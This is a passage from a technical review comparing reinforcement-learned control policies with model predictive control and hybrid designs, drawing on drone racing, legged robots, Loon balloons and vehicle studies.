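| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 4.75 | 3.27 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 7.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 4.94 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | Crashed | 5.28 |

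Green and colleagues found that the general policy was 14.52% slower on average than specialists trained on each track. Its laps took 9% longer on SplitS and 37% longer on Kidney. After a little further training on one track, the general policy matched or beat that track's specialist, with less than a quarter of the training the specialist had needed.

The real drone completed six laps on each of the four tracks, and its laps were only 6.6% slower than in simulation. This is strong evidence that the policy coped with the real drone's dynamics, but weaker evidence about sensing, because an external motion-capture system tracked the drone and a workstation ran the network.

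### Which parts of the racing method mattered

Green and colleagues scored each version by dividing its success on a track by its lap time, then averaging over the tracks. A policy that finished every track in 5 seconds would score 0.2. The general policy did far better than the earlier method, with 29 times the success rate and 7.4 times the score. These ratios seem inconsistent, because the earlier method scored 0.022, but its 2.4% success rate would give only about 0.005 with 5-second laps. The score may come from a point in training when the earlier method performed better.

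| Version of the policy with exact motion data | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.165 |
| With a recurrent network | 0.143 |
| With gates placed at random | 0.081 |
| Without weight decay | 0.111 |
| Without weight decay, never switching tracks | 0.100 |
| Without weight decay, switching at random | 0.097 |

The track generator made the largest difference. Randomly placed gates often form tracks that are impossible to fly or from which a drone would learn little. Weight decay, the L2 penalty on large weights that also helped in CoinRun, seems to have mattered more than the choice of when to switch tracks, but only at the right strength. Ten times that strength made the policy worse or destabilised training.

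The image policy scored 0.052. Its success rate was only nine percentage points below that of the policy with exact motion data, so most of the difference in score must come from slower laps. If the two measures are comparable, its laps took nearly three times as long.

The recurrent network did not help because the policy already received the drone's velocity and the position of the next two gates, which is nearly everything that determines the best action. A walking robot's policy cannot observe friction or load directly, so a history of movements gives it new information. The recurrent version flew about as fast when it succeeded but crashed more often, and it took eight hours to train instead of two. The researchers did not try a recurrent network with images, where memory would be more useful because a gate can leave the camera's view.

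### Records from the field

Laboratory trials last seconds or minutes. The longest record covered here of a learned policy controlling real machines comes from Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. Loon's learned controller was trained in simulation to keep each balloon within 50 km of a target. Bellemare and colleagues reported in Nature in 2020 that it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific.

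According to *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Loon's balloons stayed within range about 55% of the time, on flights lasting several days and sometimes weeks. The other 45% can't all be blamed on the controller, because at times no available wind blows the right way. The same paper cites simulations in which success depended heavily on the season and region, so a comparison with a controller flown elsewhere would mean little, which makes the controlled experiment especially valuable. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company put the controller into regular service across its fleet, replacing procedures engineers had written by hand. The experiment did not include MPC, which *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive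 Control* (2025) has since applied to the task.

The records for legged robots are shorter.

| Deployment | Extent | Comparison | Reported falls or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANYmals in an underground contest (Lee and colleagues) | Four 60-minute missions | None during the contest | None |
| ANYmal on a Swiss mountain trail (Miki and colleagues) | 2.2 km in 78 minutes | Suggested time for hikers, 76 minutes | None |
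| Four ANYmals in the contest's final (Miki and colleagues) | Over 1,700 m | None | None |

These results are impressive, given the difficult ground and contest rules that barred anyone from touching the robots. But the missions were too short to show that failures are rare. Even if both robots in the first row walked for all four hours without a failure, those eight robot-hours would be compatible with an average of one failure every 2.7 hours.

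By 2026, commercial use had expanded. Frey and colleagues describe robots that inspect offshore oil and gas platforms, mines and nuclear sites, and a company called RIVR that delivers parcels and food to homes. They give no hours of operation, failure counts or comparisons with other controllers for these services. The use of a legged robot also does not mean that a learned policy controls its legs.

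### What the records leave out

A claim of zero failures depends on what the researchers count as a failure. On the mountain trail, ANYmal stopped for someone to reattach a shoe and change its batteries. The policy only followed commands for speed and direction, so the record is evidence about walking and reveals little about whether the robot could have found its own way.

Human help can make a controller look better than it is. When Lee and colleagues compared walking speeds in a forest, an operator put the older, model-based controller back on its feet after each failure, and they averaged its speed over only the stretches it walked. This favoured the older controller, as they point out. Kumar and colleagues stopped testing a method after two trials if it failed badly, to protect the robot, so some of their reported failures are based on very few attempts.

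Researchers and companies also choose where to send their robots and which trials to publish. A team may abandon a route after a bad first attempt, and a company has little reason to publish its failures. Frey and colleagues add that most studies of transfer from simulation use customised hardware and that the field lacks shared benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare different groups' results.

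Remote control is the most important omission for delivery robots. RIVR combines autonomy with teleoperation, where a person drives the robot remotely. If an operator takes over twice on the way to a door and the parcel arrives on time, the company can count the delivery as a success, even though the policy might have failed without help. To judge the policy, an outsider would need to know how often operators stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

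## Direct comparisons of learned policies and model-based controllers

A fair comparison between a learned policy and a model-based controller gives both the same task, knowledge of the machine and sensor readings. Few studies do this. Some of the most careful ones come from drone racing, where drones fly close to the limits of their motors and a small error can cause a crash. In the racing studies below, the track stays the same while the physics or the sensor readings change, whereas Green and colleagues' general racing policy had to cope with new tracks.

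### Three controllers with the same drone model

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of flying a drone through seven gates in a fixed order. All three used the same simple model, which treats the drone as a rigid body and leaves out most aerodynamic effects.

Trajectory tracking first computes the fastest possible flight according to the model, which takes hours. The resulting plan specifies where the drone should be at every moment, and MPC steers the drone to follow this plan. Contouring control also uses MPC, but it follows a path without set times. At each step, it balances progress along the path against distance from it.

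The learned policy has neither a path nor a timetable. Its inputs are the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the corners of the next two gates. The researchers trained it with PPO and rewarded progress towards the centre of the next gate:

reward = distance to the gate one step ago − distance now − 0.01 × rotation rate

The drone receives a reward of −10 for crashing and 10 for finishing. If it gets 20 cm closer to the gate in one step, it receives 0.2, minus a small penalty for turning. Slow and fast flights cover the same distance, so the incentive to hurry comes from the discount factor. Training also varied the drone's thrust and drag at random.

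The researchers tested each controller from 50 random starting positions in simulation, first with the simple model and then with a realistic model of the propellers' aerodynamics. They also tested all three on a real drone. The table gives success rates and average lap times.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
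| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three with the simple model, but it lost little speed when the physics changed. The first row favours it somewhat because the policy had trained with variation similar to that test's 40 ms delay and random changes in thrust and drag. In the real flights, an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position and orientation, so these results are evidence about changes in dynamics, not about poor sensing.

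### Optimiser or objective?

The learned policy differed from the MPC methods both in how it was optimised and in what it was optimised for. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effects of these differences.

In one experiment, reinforcement learning did no better than MPC when trained to minimise the same tracking error. The policy followed the planned trajectory less accurately than MPC did, with both the simple and the realistic model. Both controllers matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds with the simple model, and both failed with the realistic one.

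The other experiment used the same learning algorithm to train two policies with different objectives, one to track the trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates. Neither policy was trained with domain randomisation. With the realistic model, the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate.

| Method | Tracking objective, realistic model | Gate-progress objective, realistic model |
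|---|---|---|
| MPC | Fails | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Fails | Succeeds |

A timetable is fragile because the fastest plan uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind can't catch up. Suppose the plan assumes an acceleration of 20 m/s² along a straight, but the real drone manages only 18 m/s². The drone is 25 cm behind schedule after half a second and a metre behind after one second. By then its scheduled position may be round the next corner, and steering towards it can make the drone cut the corner and hit a gate. The gate-progress policy instead keeps flying to the next gate from wherever the drone is. Contouring control drops the timetable but still needs a path, which is consistent with its intermediate results.

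This is good evidence that the objective made the difference, because each experiment changed only one thing. It also shows that the policy could cope with the realistic model without domain randomisation. But the comparison is incomplete, because Song and colleagues did not test sampling-based MPC, which tries many random action sequences in the model. They argue that classical optimal control can't optimise gate progress because the objective lacks the smooth, convex form that its solvers need. Sampling-based MPC doesn't need that form, so planning with a model may be compatible with the better objective.

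### Safer tuning and a stronger MPC

The failure rates of the MPC methods depend on how hard the researchers pushed them. In earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, trajectory tracking completed every real flight and averaged 6.12 seconds per lap when the planner assumed less thrust than the drone could deliver. Contouring control, introduced in *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), averaged 5.8 seconds after its developers gave up some speed for reliability.

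The learned policy's lap times are 8% to 13% shorter than those of these safer versions, which is a large margin in a race. An operator who cares more about avoiding crashes than about speed would probably prefer a 6.12-second lap that always succeeds to a 5.35-second lap that succeeds 85% of the time.

A later version of contouring control removed most of the difference in speed as well. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) surrounded the path with a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, and the controller can take any line inside it. The original controller discouraged collisions only indirectly, by giving more weight to the path near a gate. The researchers also used flight data to correct the drone model and an automatic search to tune the controller for fast laps. They tested it on the same track and with the same type of drone as Song and colleagues.

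| Controller on the real drone | Average lap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| MPCC++ with the simple model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++ with the corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Song and colleagues' learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

Automatic tuning alone did not make the original controller reliable, but the tunnel did, even with the simple drone model. This result supports Song and colleagues' view that the formulation of the task matters a great deal, but also shows that MPC can benefit from a better one.

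The results do not establish that MPCC++ is safer than the learned policy, because ten flights without a crash are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The tuning of MPCC++ also used more information, since it was done in a simulator fitted to real flights on the same track, whereas the learned policy had trained only on the simple model. Krinner and colleagues prove that a controller with rigid tunnel walls always stays inside them, but they had to soften the walls to make the calculation fast and stable enough for real flight. They acknowledge that MPCC++ takes considerably more engineering than a learned policy, including work to handle delays and solver failures.

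Song and colleagues also left out the kinds of MPC designed for model errors. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) describes robust MPC as a way to handle model errors of limited size, and adaptive MPC as a way to handle dynamics that change over time. Without these methods, the racing results can't support a general claim that MPC is fragile.

Robust MPC would not necessarily have won the race, however, because its caution would slow the drone near the limits of its motors, as the lower thrust limit did. Adaptive MPC is the more important omission, because it could update its estimate of thrust as the battery drains. The learned policy had no such mechanism, but in a separate test with a more powerful drone, it completed all 15 laps, including three with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply.

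### Swift and the failure of learned baselines

Song and colleagues' drone always had accurate information about its position. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing system that had to work out its position from its onboard camera and motion sensors.

Swift uses reinforcement learning only for its last stage, the control policy, rather than end to end. One program estimates the drone's motion from camera images and inertial measurements, and a neural network finds the corners of the gates in each image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses the detected gates to correct the drift in the motion estimate. The policy receives the corrected estimate as part of a list of 31 numbers and outputs the thrust and rotation rates.

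Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races won by Swift |
|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 of 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 of 9 |

It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent and four followed a collision with a gate. In the other two, it was slower than its opponent.

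These races are strong evidence of skill in familiar conditions. Swift's perception system relies on the track looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes. Human pilots cope with such changes easily. Because perception is a separate module, engineers could address this weakness by training the gate detector on more varied images, without changing the racing policy.

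To prepare the policy for the real drone, Kaufmann and colleagues first trained it in an ordinary simulation. They then flew the drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true movement. They used these flights to model the errors in Swift's position estimates and the difference between real and simulated acceleration. Finally, they added both models to the simulator and gave the policy a fifth as much training as before.

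Swift was compared with three baselines in simulation. Two were policies trained by reinforcement learning, one in ideal conditions and the other with domain randomisation. The third used model predictive control (MPC) to track the fastest trajectory.

| Dynamics | True state | Noisy state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | All four finish, MPC fastest | Only Swift finishes |
| Realistic | Only Swift finishes | Only Swift finishes |

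None of the baselines completed a lap in any of the three shifted settings. The learned policies failed as badly as MPC, even with domain randomisation.

The test favoured Swift, because the noise came from the same error model that Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Swift with baselines that lacked this data is not entirely fair, so they gave the baselines the noise model's predictions and repeated the test with noisy estimates and simple dynamics. The baselines got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably. Swift's training had also taken into account how uncertain those predictions were.

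### Why the two racing studies disagree

Song and colleagues' policy finished every run in the realistic simulation, whether or not it was trained with noise, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues' learned baselines finished none. Sensor noise explains only part of the difference, because the baselines also failed when they were given the true state and only the dynamics had changed.

The objective can't be the whole explanation either, because the baseline policies also came from a method that rewards progress towards the next gate. Both studies also took their realistic aerodynamics from the same earlier simulator. A more likely explanation is how well training represented the drone. Song and colleagues measured their drone carefully and included its control delay in training, while the basic learned baseline was trained with idealised dynamics. The drones also differed, and neither study tested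 which difference mattered.

Together, the studies suggest that a task-level objective makes a policy more tolerant of simulator errors, but not immune to them. Swift succeeded because its developers measured the conditions it would face and trained it for them, so its success is weaker evidence of generalisation than zero-shot success in unmeasured conditions would be.

### Giving both controllers the same help

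Comparisons can also mislead when researchers put more effort into one controller than the other. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier studies in which drones followed a moving target position. Researchers had usually trained the learned policies on a precisely defined objective, but had often tuned the classical controllers by hand, sometimes for hovering. Many of the classical controllers also could not use information about where the target would go next.

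Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences when they compared a PPO policy with a geometric controller in simulation. A geometric controller uses the drone's equations of motion to calculate the thrust and torque that should correct its current errors. It is model-based but, unlike MPC, does not search through future actions. Both controllers were optimized for the same objective on the same curved paths, and both received the next ten target positions.

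The learned policy and the geometric controller then performed similarly. For an ordinary drone, the learned policy's typical position error was 11.9 cm and the geometric controller's was 15.8 cm. With an arm fixed to the drone, the geometric controller earned a slightly higher reward, 13.8 compared with 13.6 out of a possible 15. The learned policy corrected large errors faster but left a small permanent error, whereas the geometric controller's error eventually fell to almost zero.

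This difference mattered most when the drone had little time. In a ball-catching test, the learned policy caught 99% of balls and the geometric controller 97% when they had 1.99 seconds to reach the ball. With 1.09 seconds, the learned policy caught them all and the geometric controller only 37%. A learned policy's advantage in racing may therefore be weak evidence of an advantage in slower work, such as inspection.

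### Fast dynamics missing from the model

Simple models often leave out fast effects, such as the short time a motor takes to respond. Leaving them out can be dangerous if the controller reacts strongly to every error.

The delivery robot's steering rule, u = −kx, shows why. A gain of k = 1 was ideal when the wheel response b was 1, but suppose each steering command now takes effect one step late:

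next x = current x − k × previous x

With the delay and k = 1, the robot's position goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 cm and keeps swinging from side to side, although this gain is ideal without the delay. With the delay and k = 0.25, it goes 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1 cm and settles, and this lower gain also works without the delay.

Kunapuli and colleagues studied a similar omission. They trained or tuned each controller in two simulators, one of which left out the motors' response time and limits, and then tested all the resulting controllers with these effects included.

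| Controller | Position error, prepared without motor effects | Position error, prepared with motor effects |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 86 cm | 16 cm |
| Geometric controller | 23 cm | 18 cm |

The learned policy did very badly when trained without the motor effects, but it slightly outperformed the geometric controller when trained with them. A likely reason is that a neural network can learn to exploit an unrealistically fast response in ways that a controller with eight adjustable gains cannot.

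The same study found no such weakness when the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied by up to 20%. A policy trained with fixed values still had a typical error of only 12.4 cm. The policy could handle wrong values in the equations of motion, but not a missing part. Domain randomisation over mass and thrust may therefore offer little protection against an effect that the simulator omits.

*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in a simulated motor. The learning methods collected data from a motor with an extra lag, but did not observe the part of its state that caused it. A model-free method learned a score for each action, while a model-based one first fitted a simple model of the motor. The researchers then made each controller as fast as possible while keeping a fixed safety margin against instability.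 The table shows how long the motor took to complete most of a requested movement, as a multiple of the motor's main response time.

| Neglected lag | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

Even a lag of 0.01 made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower. Svedlund and colleagues cite their earlier finding that smoothing the measurements and commands considerably reduces this sensitivity to lag, although the model-free method remained less robust.

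This result should not be applied directly to deep reinforcement learning, because the controllers were linear, with a few learned numbers in place of a neural network. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) also warns that learned neural network controllers can be sensitive to model mismatch, but Kunapuli and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence of the three. Their experiment is a serious objection to the idea that model-free training is naturally robust to whatever its simulator leaves out, but a weaker one to learned control in general, because the policy did well once training included the motors.

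### Cars, cruise control and energy use

In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) compared how well a learned policy, MPC and a Stanley controller brought a sliding car back under control. They first trained the policy to race, which taught it to drift, and then trained it to recover from slides. The Stanley controller steers according to the car's direction and distance from the path while holding the car's speed constant.

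In simulation, the controllers were tested from 294 starting states. Many were far more extreme than any in training, with the car sliding at up to 80° to the direction it was facing, compared with at most 20° in training. The Stanley controller recovered from 38 states, MPC from 43 and the learned policy from 109. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the learned policy beat the Stanley controller from all three starting states tested. From one state, the learned policy recovered half the time, while the Stanley controller never recovered.

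The policy clearly generalised beyond its training states, but the comparison with MPC was uneven. MPC used a simplified tyre model because the full one was too slow to run in real time, while the policy was trained and tested in a simulator with the full model, so only MPC had to cope with model error. Ilie and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have beaten the best MPC for drifting. But their result illustrates a practical advantage of learned policies, which can use a detailed model in training without having to run it while driving.

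In an energy-saving test by Svedlund and colleagues, the model-based method drove a simulated electric car over a kilometre in the same time as a TD3 policy but used about 8% less energy. The researchers left TD3's settings at their defaults. The driving conditions did not change after training, so the result is evidence about efficiency, not robustness.

Other studies suggest that the better method depends on the size of the model error. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) cites a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control in which reinforcement learning performed about as well as MPC when the model error was small and better when it was large. In a 2017 study of a pendulum on a cart, MPC performed better if engineers could measure the system's parameters accurately, but reinforcement learning did better once the model was wrong enough.

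### Testing whether a control problem merits learning

Finding out which method is better usually means building both. Schulte and colleagues propose a screening test that takes less work because it uses a model and recorded data from the system, without training a policy.

The test begins by estimating how much MPC would gain from perfect knowledge. The researchers use the recordings to determine how large the disturbances might be, then simulate many examples. One MPC plans with the ordinary model, while another knows every disturbance in advance. The knowledge advantage κ is

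κ = average of (1 − cost with perfect knowledge / cost with the ordinary model)

For example, if the costs are 60 and 100, κ = 0.4. A value near zero means the ordinary model is good enough for MPC, so the test stops there, with MPC as the recommendation.

If κ is high, the test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a policy could learn. It measures how strongly the errors depend on the system's state and the action taken. It then repeats the measurement with the errors from each recording paired with the states and actions from another, which breaks any real connection and shows how much dependence could arise by chance. The learnability score ρ is zero if the original dependence is no stronger than chance could plausibly produce, and rises towards 1 as the dependence gets stronger.

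Schulte and colleagues checked the recommendations by training PPO and SAC, another model-free method. Lower costs are better in the table.

| Problem | κ | ρ | MPC cost | Best learned policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, random noise in velocity | 0.11 | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Cart and pole, random noise in the full state | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Cart and pole, track force missing from the model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
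| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | Not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 |
| Drone near the ground, air effects missing from the model | 0.04 | Not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

The test recommended learning only for the cart with the missing track force, the only problem where a learned policy beat MPC. Noise in the full state had a large effect on MPC, but it was random, so there was nothing for a policy to learn. The reactor's model was wrong, but the reactor changed so slowly that MPC had time to correct the resulting errors. On the four problems where the test recommended MPC, running the test was 7 to 21 times faster than tuning and training the policies.

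Five small problems are too few to establish how reliable the test is. A positive result doesn't guarantee success, since SAC beat MPC on the track-force problem but PPO failed to learn. The method is slow for larger systems and exceeded a two-hour limit with ten measured outputs. The agents also seem to have trained with the disturbances present, so a positive result doesn't imply that a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator would cope without further training.

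A more basic gap is that the test estimates what MPC would gain from better knowledge of the dynamics, but not what a controller could gain from a better objective. If MPC accurately follows a poor plan, κ can be close to zero even though a policy trained directly on the task would do much better.

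## Learned policies guided by a model-based controller

In the racing comparisons, learned policies benefited from an objective tied directly to the task, while MPC had a model that engineers could inspect and correct. Hybrid controllers are designed to combine both advantages. They differ in what the model does and in whether it still runs after training.

| Design | What the model does in training | What the model does in use |
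|---|---|---|
| Guided policy search | Produces examples for a network to imitate | Nothing |
| Planner-supplied reference | Sets targets, such as where to put each foot | Keeps setting targets |
| Residual policy | Produces a base action, which the policy corrects | The same |
| MPC inside the policy | Turns a cost chosen by a network into an action | The same |
| Learned terminal value | Plans ahead and helps to train an estimate of later costs | Plans a short way ahead, then relies on that estimate |

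*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes other arrangements, in which some controllers switch between MPC and a learned policy on safety grounds and others use a learned policy to adjust MPC's settings. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) uses the second approach for two-legged walking on slippery and rough ground. Another reason to follow Lee's advice and leave as much as possible to MPC is that a policy with a smaller job can learn from less experience and may generalise better.

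### Imitating a planner

Guided policy search dates from the early 2010s and is the hybrid training method behind Levine and colleagues' bottle-capping robot. Training repeats three steps:

1. An optimiser finds a good movement for each of several starting positions. It can use information that only the laboratory provides, such as the exact position of the bottle.
2. A network learns by supervised learning to produce the same actions from camera images.
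3. The optimiser revises its movements to stay closer to what the network does, so that the examples don't demand things the network can't reproduce.

In 2016, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues used MPC as the guide when training policies for drones.

The finished policy runs fast because it doesn't need the optimiser or its model. Guided policy search makes a policy easier to train, but it helps the policy cope with a later change in its environment only if the training examples covered that change.

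### Following footholds from a planner

*DTC*, or deep tracking control (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023), keeps the planner running after training to get the four-legged robot ANYmal across ground with few safe places to step. The planner uses a height map and a simplified model of the robot to choose where each foot should land. The policy receives these footholds, the joint angles that would reach them and the timing of each step, along with ordinary sensor readings. It sets the joint positions 50 times a second.

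Part of the reward depends on the distance d between a foot and its foothold when the foot lands:

reward = −ln(d² + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the reward finite. Halving the foot's distance from its target foothold adds about 1.4 to the reward, whether the distance falls from 20 cm to 10 cm or from 2 cm to 1 cm, so training still rewards greater precision when the foot is already close. On flat ground, the real robot's feet landed an average of 2.3 cm from their target footholds.

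During training, the planner usually replanned only when a foot landed, about every half-second. Replanning at every time step had led to policies that did little to hit the targets, because the planner kept adjusting the targets to suit the robot after it missed them. In use, the planner runs about 400 times a second to respond quickly to disturbances.

The next table compares DTC with two planner-based controllers and with Miki and colleagues' learned policy.

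| Test | Planner-based controllers | Learned policy | DTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated obstacle course with stepping stones | Completed it | Could not complete it | Completed it |
| Real floor with a gap missing from the map | Failed in 10 trials | Not tested | Succeeded in 5 trials |
| Real 10 cm gap, visible to the robot | Not tested | Got stuck | Succeeded in 10 trials |

When a foot dropped into the hidden gap, the robot's motion no longer matched the planned motion, and the planners' scripted recovery moves were not enough. DTC's policy had trained with faulty maps, so it could ignore both the map and the plan and recover using what the robot sensed through its legs.

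Differences in training terrain could explain some of the learned policy's failures, so Jenelten and colleagues retrained another learned policy on DTC's terrain in simulation. It matched DTC where footholds were plentiful, as on stairs and rough slopes, but did notably worse on stepping stones, beams and gaps. A robot that learns by trial and error seldom crosses such ground by luck, so it earns few rewards to learn from. A planner can indicate where to step from the start, so its guidance helps most where footholds are scarce and adds little on ordinary rough ground.

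After training, the researchers also replaced the planner with a slower one that accounts for the full geometry of the legs. The robot could then climb a 48 cm box without retraining, up from a reliable limit of about 40 cm. A better model can therefore improve the performance of a policy whose weights are fixed. The swap worked because the two planners choose similar footholds, and Jenelten and colleagues expect worse tracking on obstacles that produce unfamiliar foothold patterns.

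The planner can also pass its errors to the policy. In simulation, the researchers added height errors of up to 50 cm to the map, so that the planner chose footholds for ground that wasn't there. The success rate did not change on flat ground, but on rough ground it fell in proportion to the error once the error reached 10 cm. The real robot, however, kept its balance in all three trials in which a plate tipped under it and left the map wrong by up to 40 cm.

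### Correcting a base action

A residual policy adds a learned correction to the output of an existing controller:

action = base action + learned correction

Training can begin with corrections near zero, so the robot starts from reasonable behaviour instead of random movements. Designers often limit the size of the corrections, which also limits how much the corrections can help.

The delivery robot's cautious steering rule, −(2/3)x, can serve as the base action, with a correction of at most 1 cm added to it. If the wheel response b is 1, even the worst corrections leave the robot within 1.5 cm of centre in the long run. If b rises to 3.5, the base action alone multiplies every error by −4/3, so errors grow. The best correction takes up to 3.5 cm off the resulting error at each step, so errors smaller than 10.5 cm shrink, but larger ones still grow.

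Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for a linear base controller that is stable according to its model. A limited correction cannot make the system unstable, though it can enlarge the region in which the system settles. The proof assumes that the model's error stays below a fixed limit. The delivery robot with b = 3.5 violates this assumption because the model's error grows with x.

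Their experiments concern vibration in a vehicle's powertrain. The gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth, which the linear model leaves out. The base controller is an H₂ controller, a standard linear design that limits the average effect of disturbances. The researchers trained one policy to correct this controller and another to control the powertrain without it. Both policies trained with six physical properties, including the masses and the size of the gap, varying by up to 50%. The table gives average tracking errors in simulation.

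| Test | Base controller alone | Learned policy alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that matches the linear model | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Random properties | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Every combination of extreme properties | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |

The combination beat the learned policy in every test, but it beat the base controller only at the extremes, where its errors also varied less than a third as much as the base controller's. When the model was right, the learned correction made control worse. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that they randomised too widely, which would make the corrections too cautious. The combination is therefore most useful where bad cases matter. All these test conditions lay within the ranges used in training, so the results do not show how the correction would handle unfamiliar physics. The combined controller also transferred to a physical test bench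 without further tuning.

A residual policy can correct MPC too. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) added learned joint torques to those from an MPC controller for a humanoid robot. They trained the policy only on flat ground. In simulation, the robot then crossed uneven ground where it soon fell under MPC alone, because its feet touched down earlier or later than planned. When its feet caught on higher steps, the researchers raised the planned foot height from 7.5 cm to 15 cm, and the policy worked with the new setting without retraining.

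Jeon and colleagues did not report how an end-to-end policy handled the uneven ground, so the test doesn't establish that MPC made the residual policy generalise. They did train an end-to-end policy on flat ground with the same rewards. It reached similar speeds, but it tapped the robot's feet so rapidly that the robot glided across the floor, which they think is unlikely to work on a real machine. The residual policy produced recognisable steps, and the real robot used it to walk forwards and sideways and to turn. Guidance can therefore keep a policy from exploiting faults in its simulator.

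### MPC as a layer of the policy

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, put MPC inside a drone-racing policy. A network reads the observations and outputs the coefficients of a cost function. MPC then uses its model of the drone to find the actions that minimise this cost over the next few steps. If zₖ lists the drone's predicted state and action at step k, the cost is

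sum over k of (zₖᵀQₖzₖ + pₖᵀzₖ)

The network sets Qₖ, which penalises large values of each quantity, and pₖ, which favours one direction over the other. PPO trains the network with much the same reward for progress through the gates as in Song and colleagues' study. This training requires calculating how a small change in the cost would alter MPC's action, so the researchers use a differentiable MPC. MPC's objective is thus learned from gate progress, a design that Song and colleagues' comparison did not test.

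Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned only that the robot should return to the centre in one step, and MPC works out the steering u from the model x′ = x + bu. With b = 1, MPC steers by −x. If new wheels raise b to 2.5 and an engineer updates the model, MPC steers by −x/2.5 and still returns the robot to the centre in one step, although training never included such wheels. If nobody updates the model, MPC still steers by −x, and the robot overshoots the centre and ends each step farther from it.

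Romero and colleagues compared three controllers in a realistic simulator: their hybrid, a PPO policy trained under the same conditions, and MPC that tracks the fastest planned trajectory. In two tests, the drone started anywhere in a 3 m cube, compared with a 1 m cube in training. In the third, a gust pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight over a two-metre stretch of a vertical track. There was no wind in training. The table gives success rates and average speeds.

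| Test | PPO | MPC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider starts | 75%, 7.7 m/s | 65%, 4.2 m/s | 90%, 6.5 m/s |
| Vertical track, wider starts | 54%, 10.6 m/s | 72%, 4.3 m/s | 64%, 10.1 m/s |
| Vertical track, strong wind | 6.5%, 10.7 m/s | 0%, 6.4 m/s | 83%, 10.8 m/s |

The hybrid coped with the wind even though its model, like the one used by MPC alone, did not include it. After the gust, MPC alone had to catch up with its planned trajectory. PPO had no trajectory to follow, but the gust put the drone in states that were not in its training. The hybrid could plan from the drone's new position and speed without returning to a fixed trajectory, which would explain its success, although the researchers did not isolate the cause. Guidance also helped with unfamiliar starting positions, except that plain MPC was safer on the vertical track, where it flew at less than half the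 speed.

In another test, Romero and colleagues raised the drone's mass by up to 27%, changed its inertia by up to 80%, and changed its limits on rotation speed by up to 40%. The hybrid had higher success rates than PPO across these changes, but they did not test plain MPC. They credit the model inside the policy for the hybrid's advantage, though their description doesn't make clear whether they gave that model the new values. The test therefore shows either the benefit of a correct model or the hybrid's ability to tolerate a wrong one.

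Guidance made no visible difference in ordinary transfer to a real drone. On the SplitS track, the hybrid succeeded in 87.5% of runs with an average lap of 5.40 seconds, and PPO succeeded in 85.7% with an average of 5.39 seconds.

### Learning what lies beyond the plan

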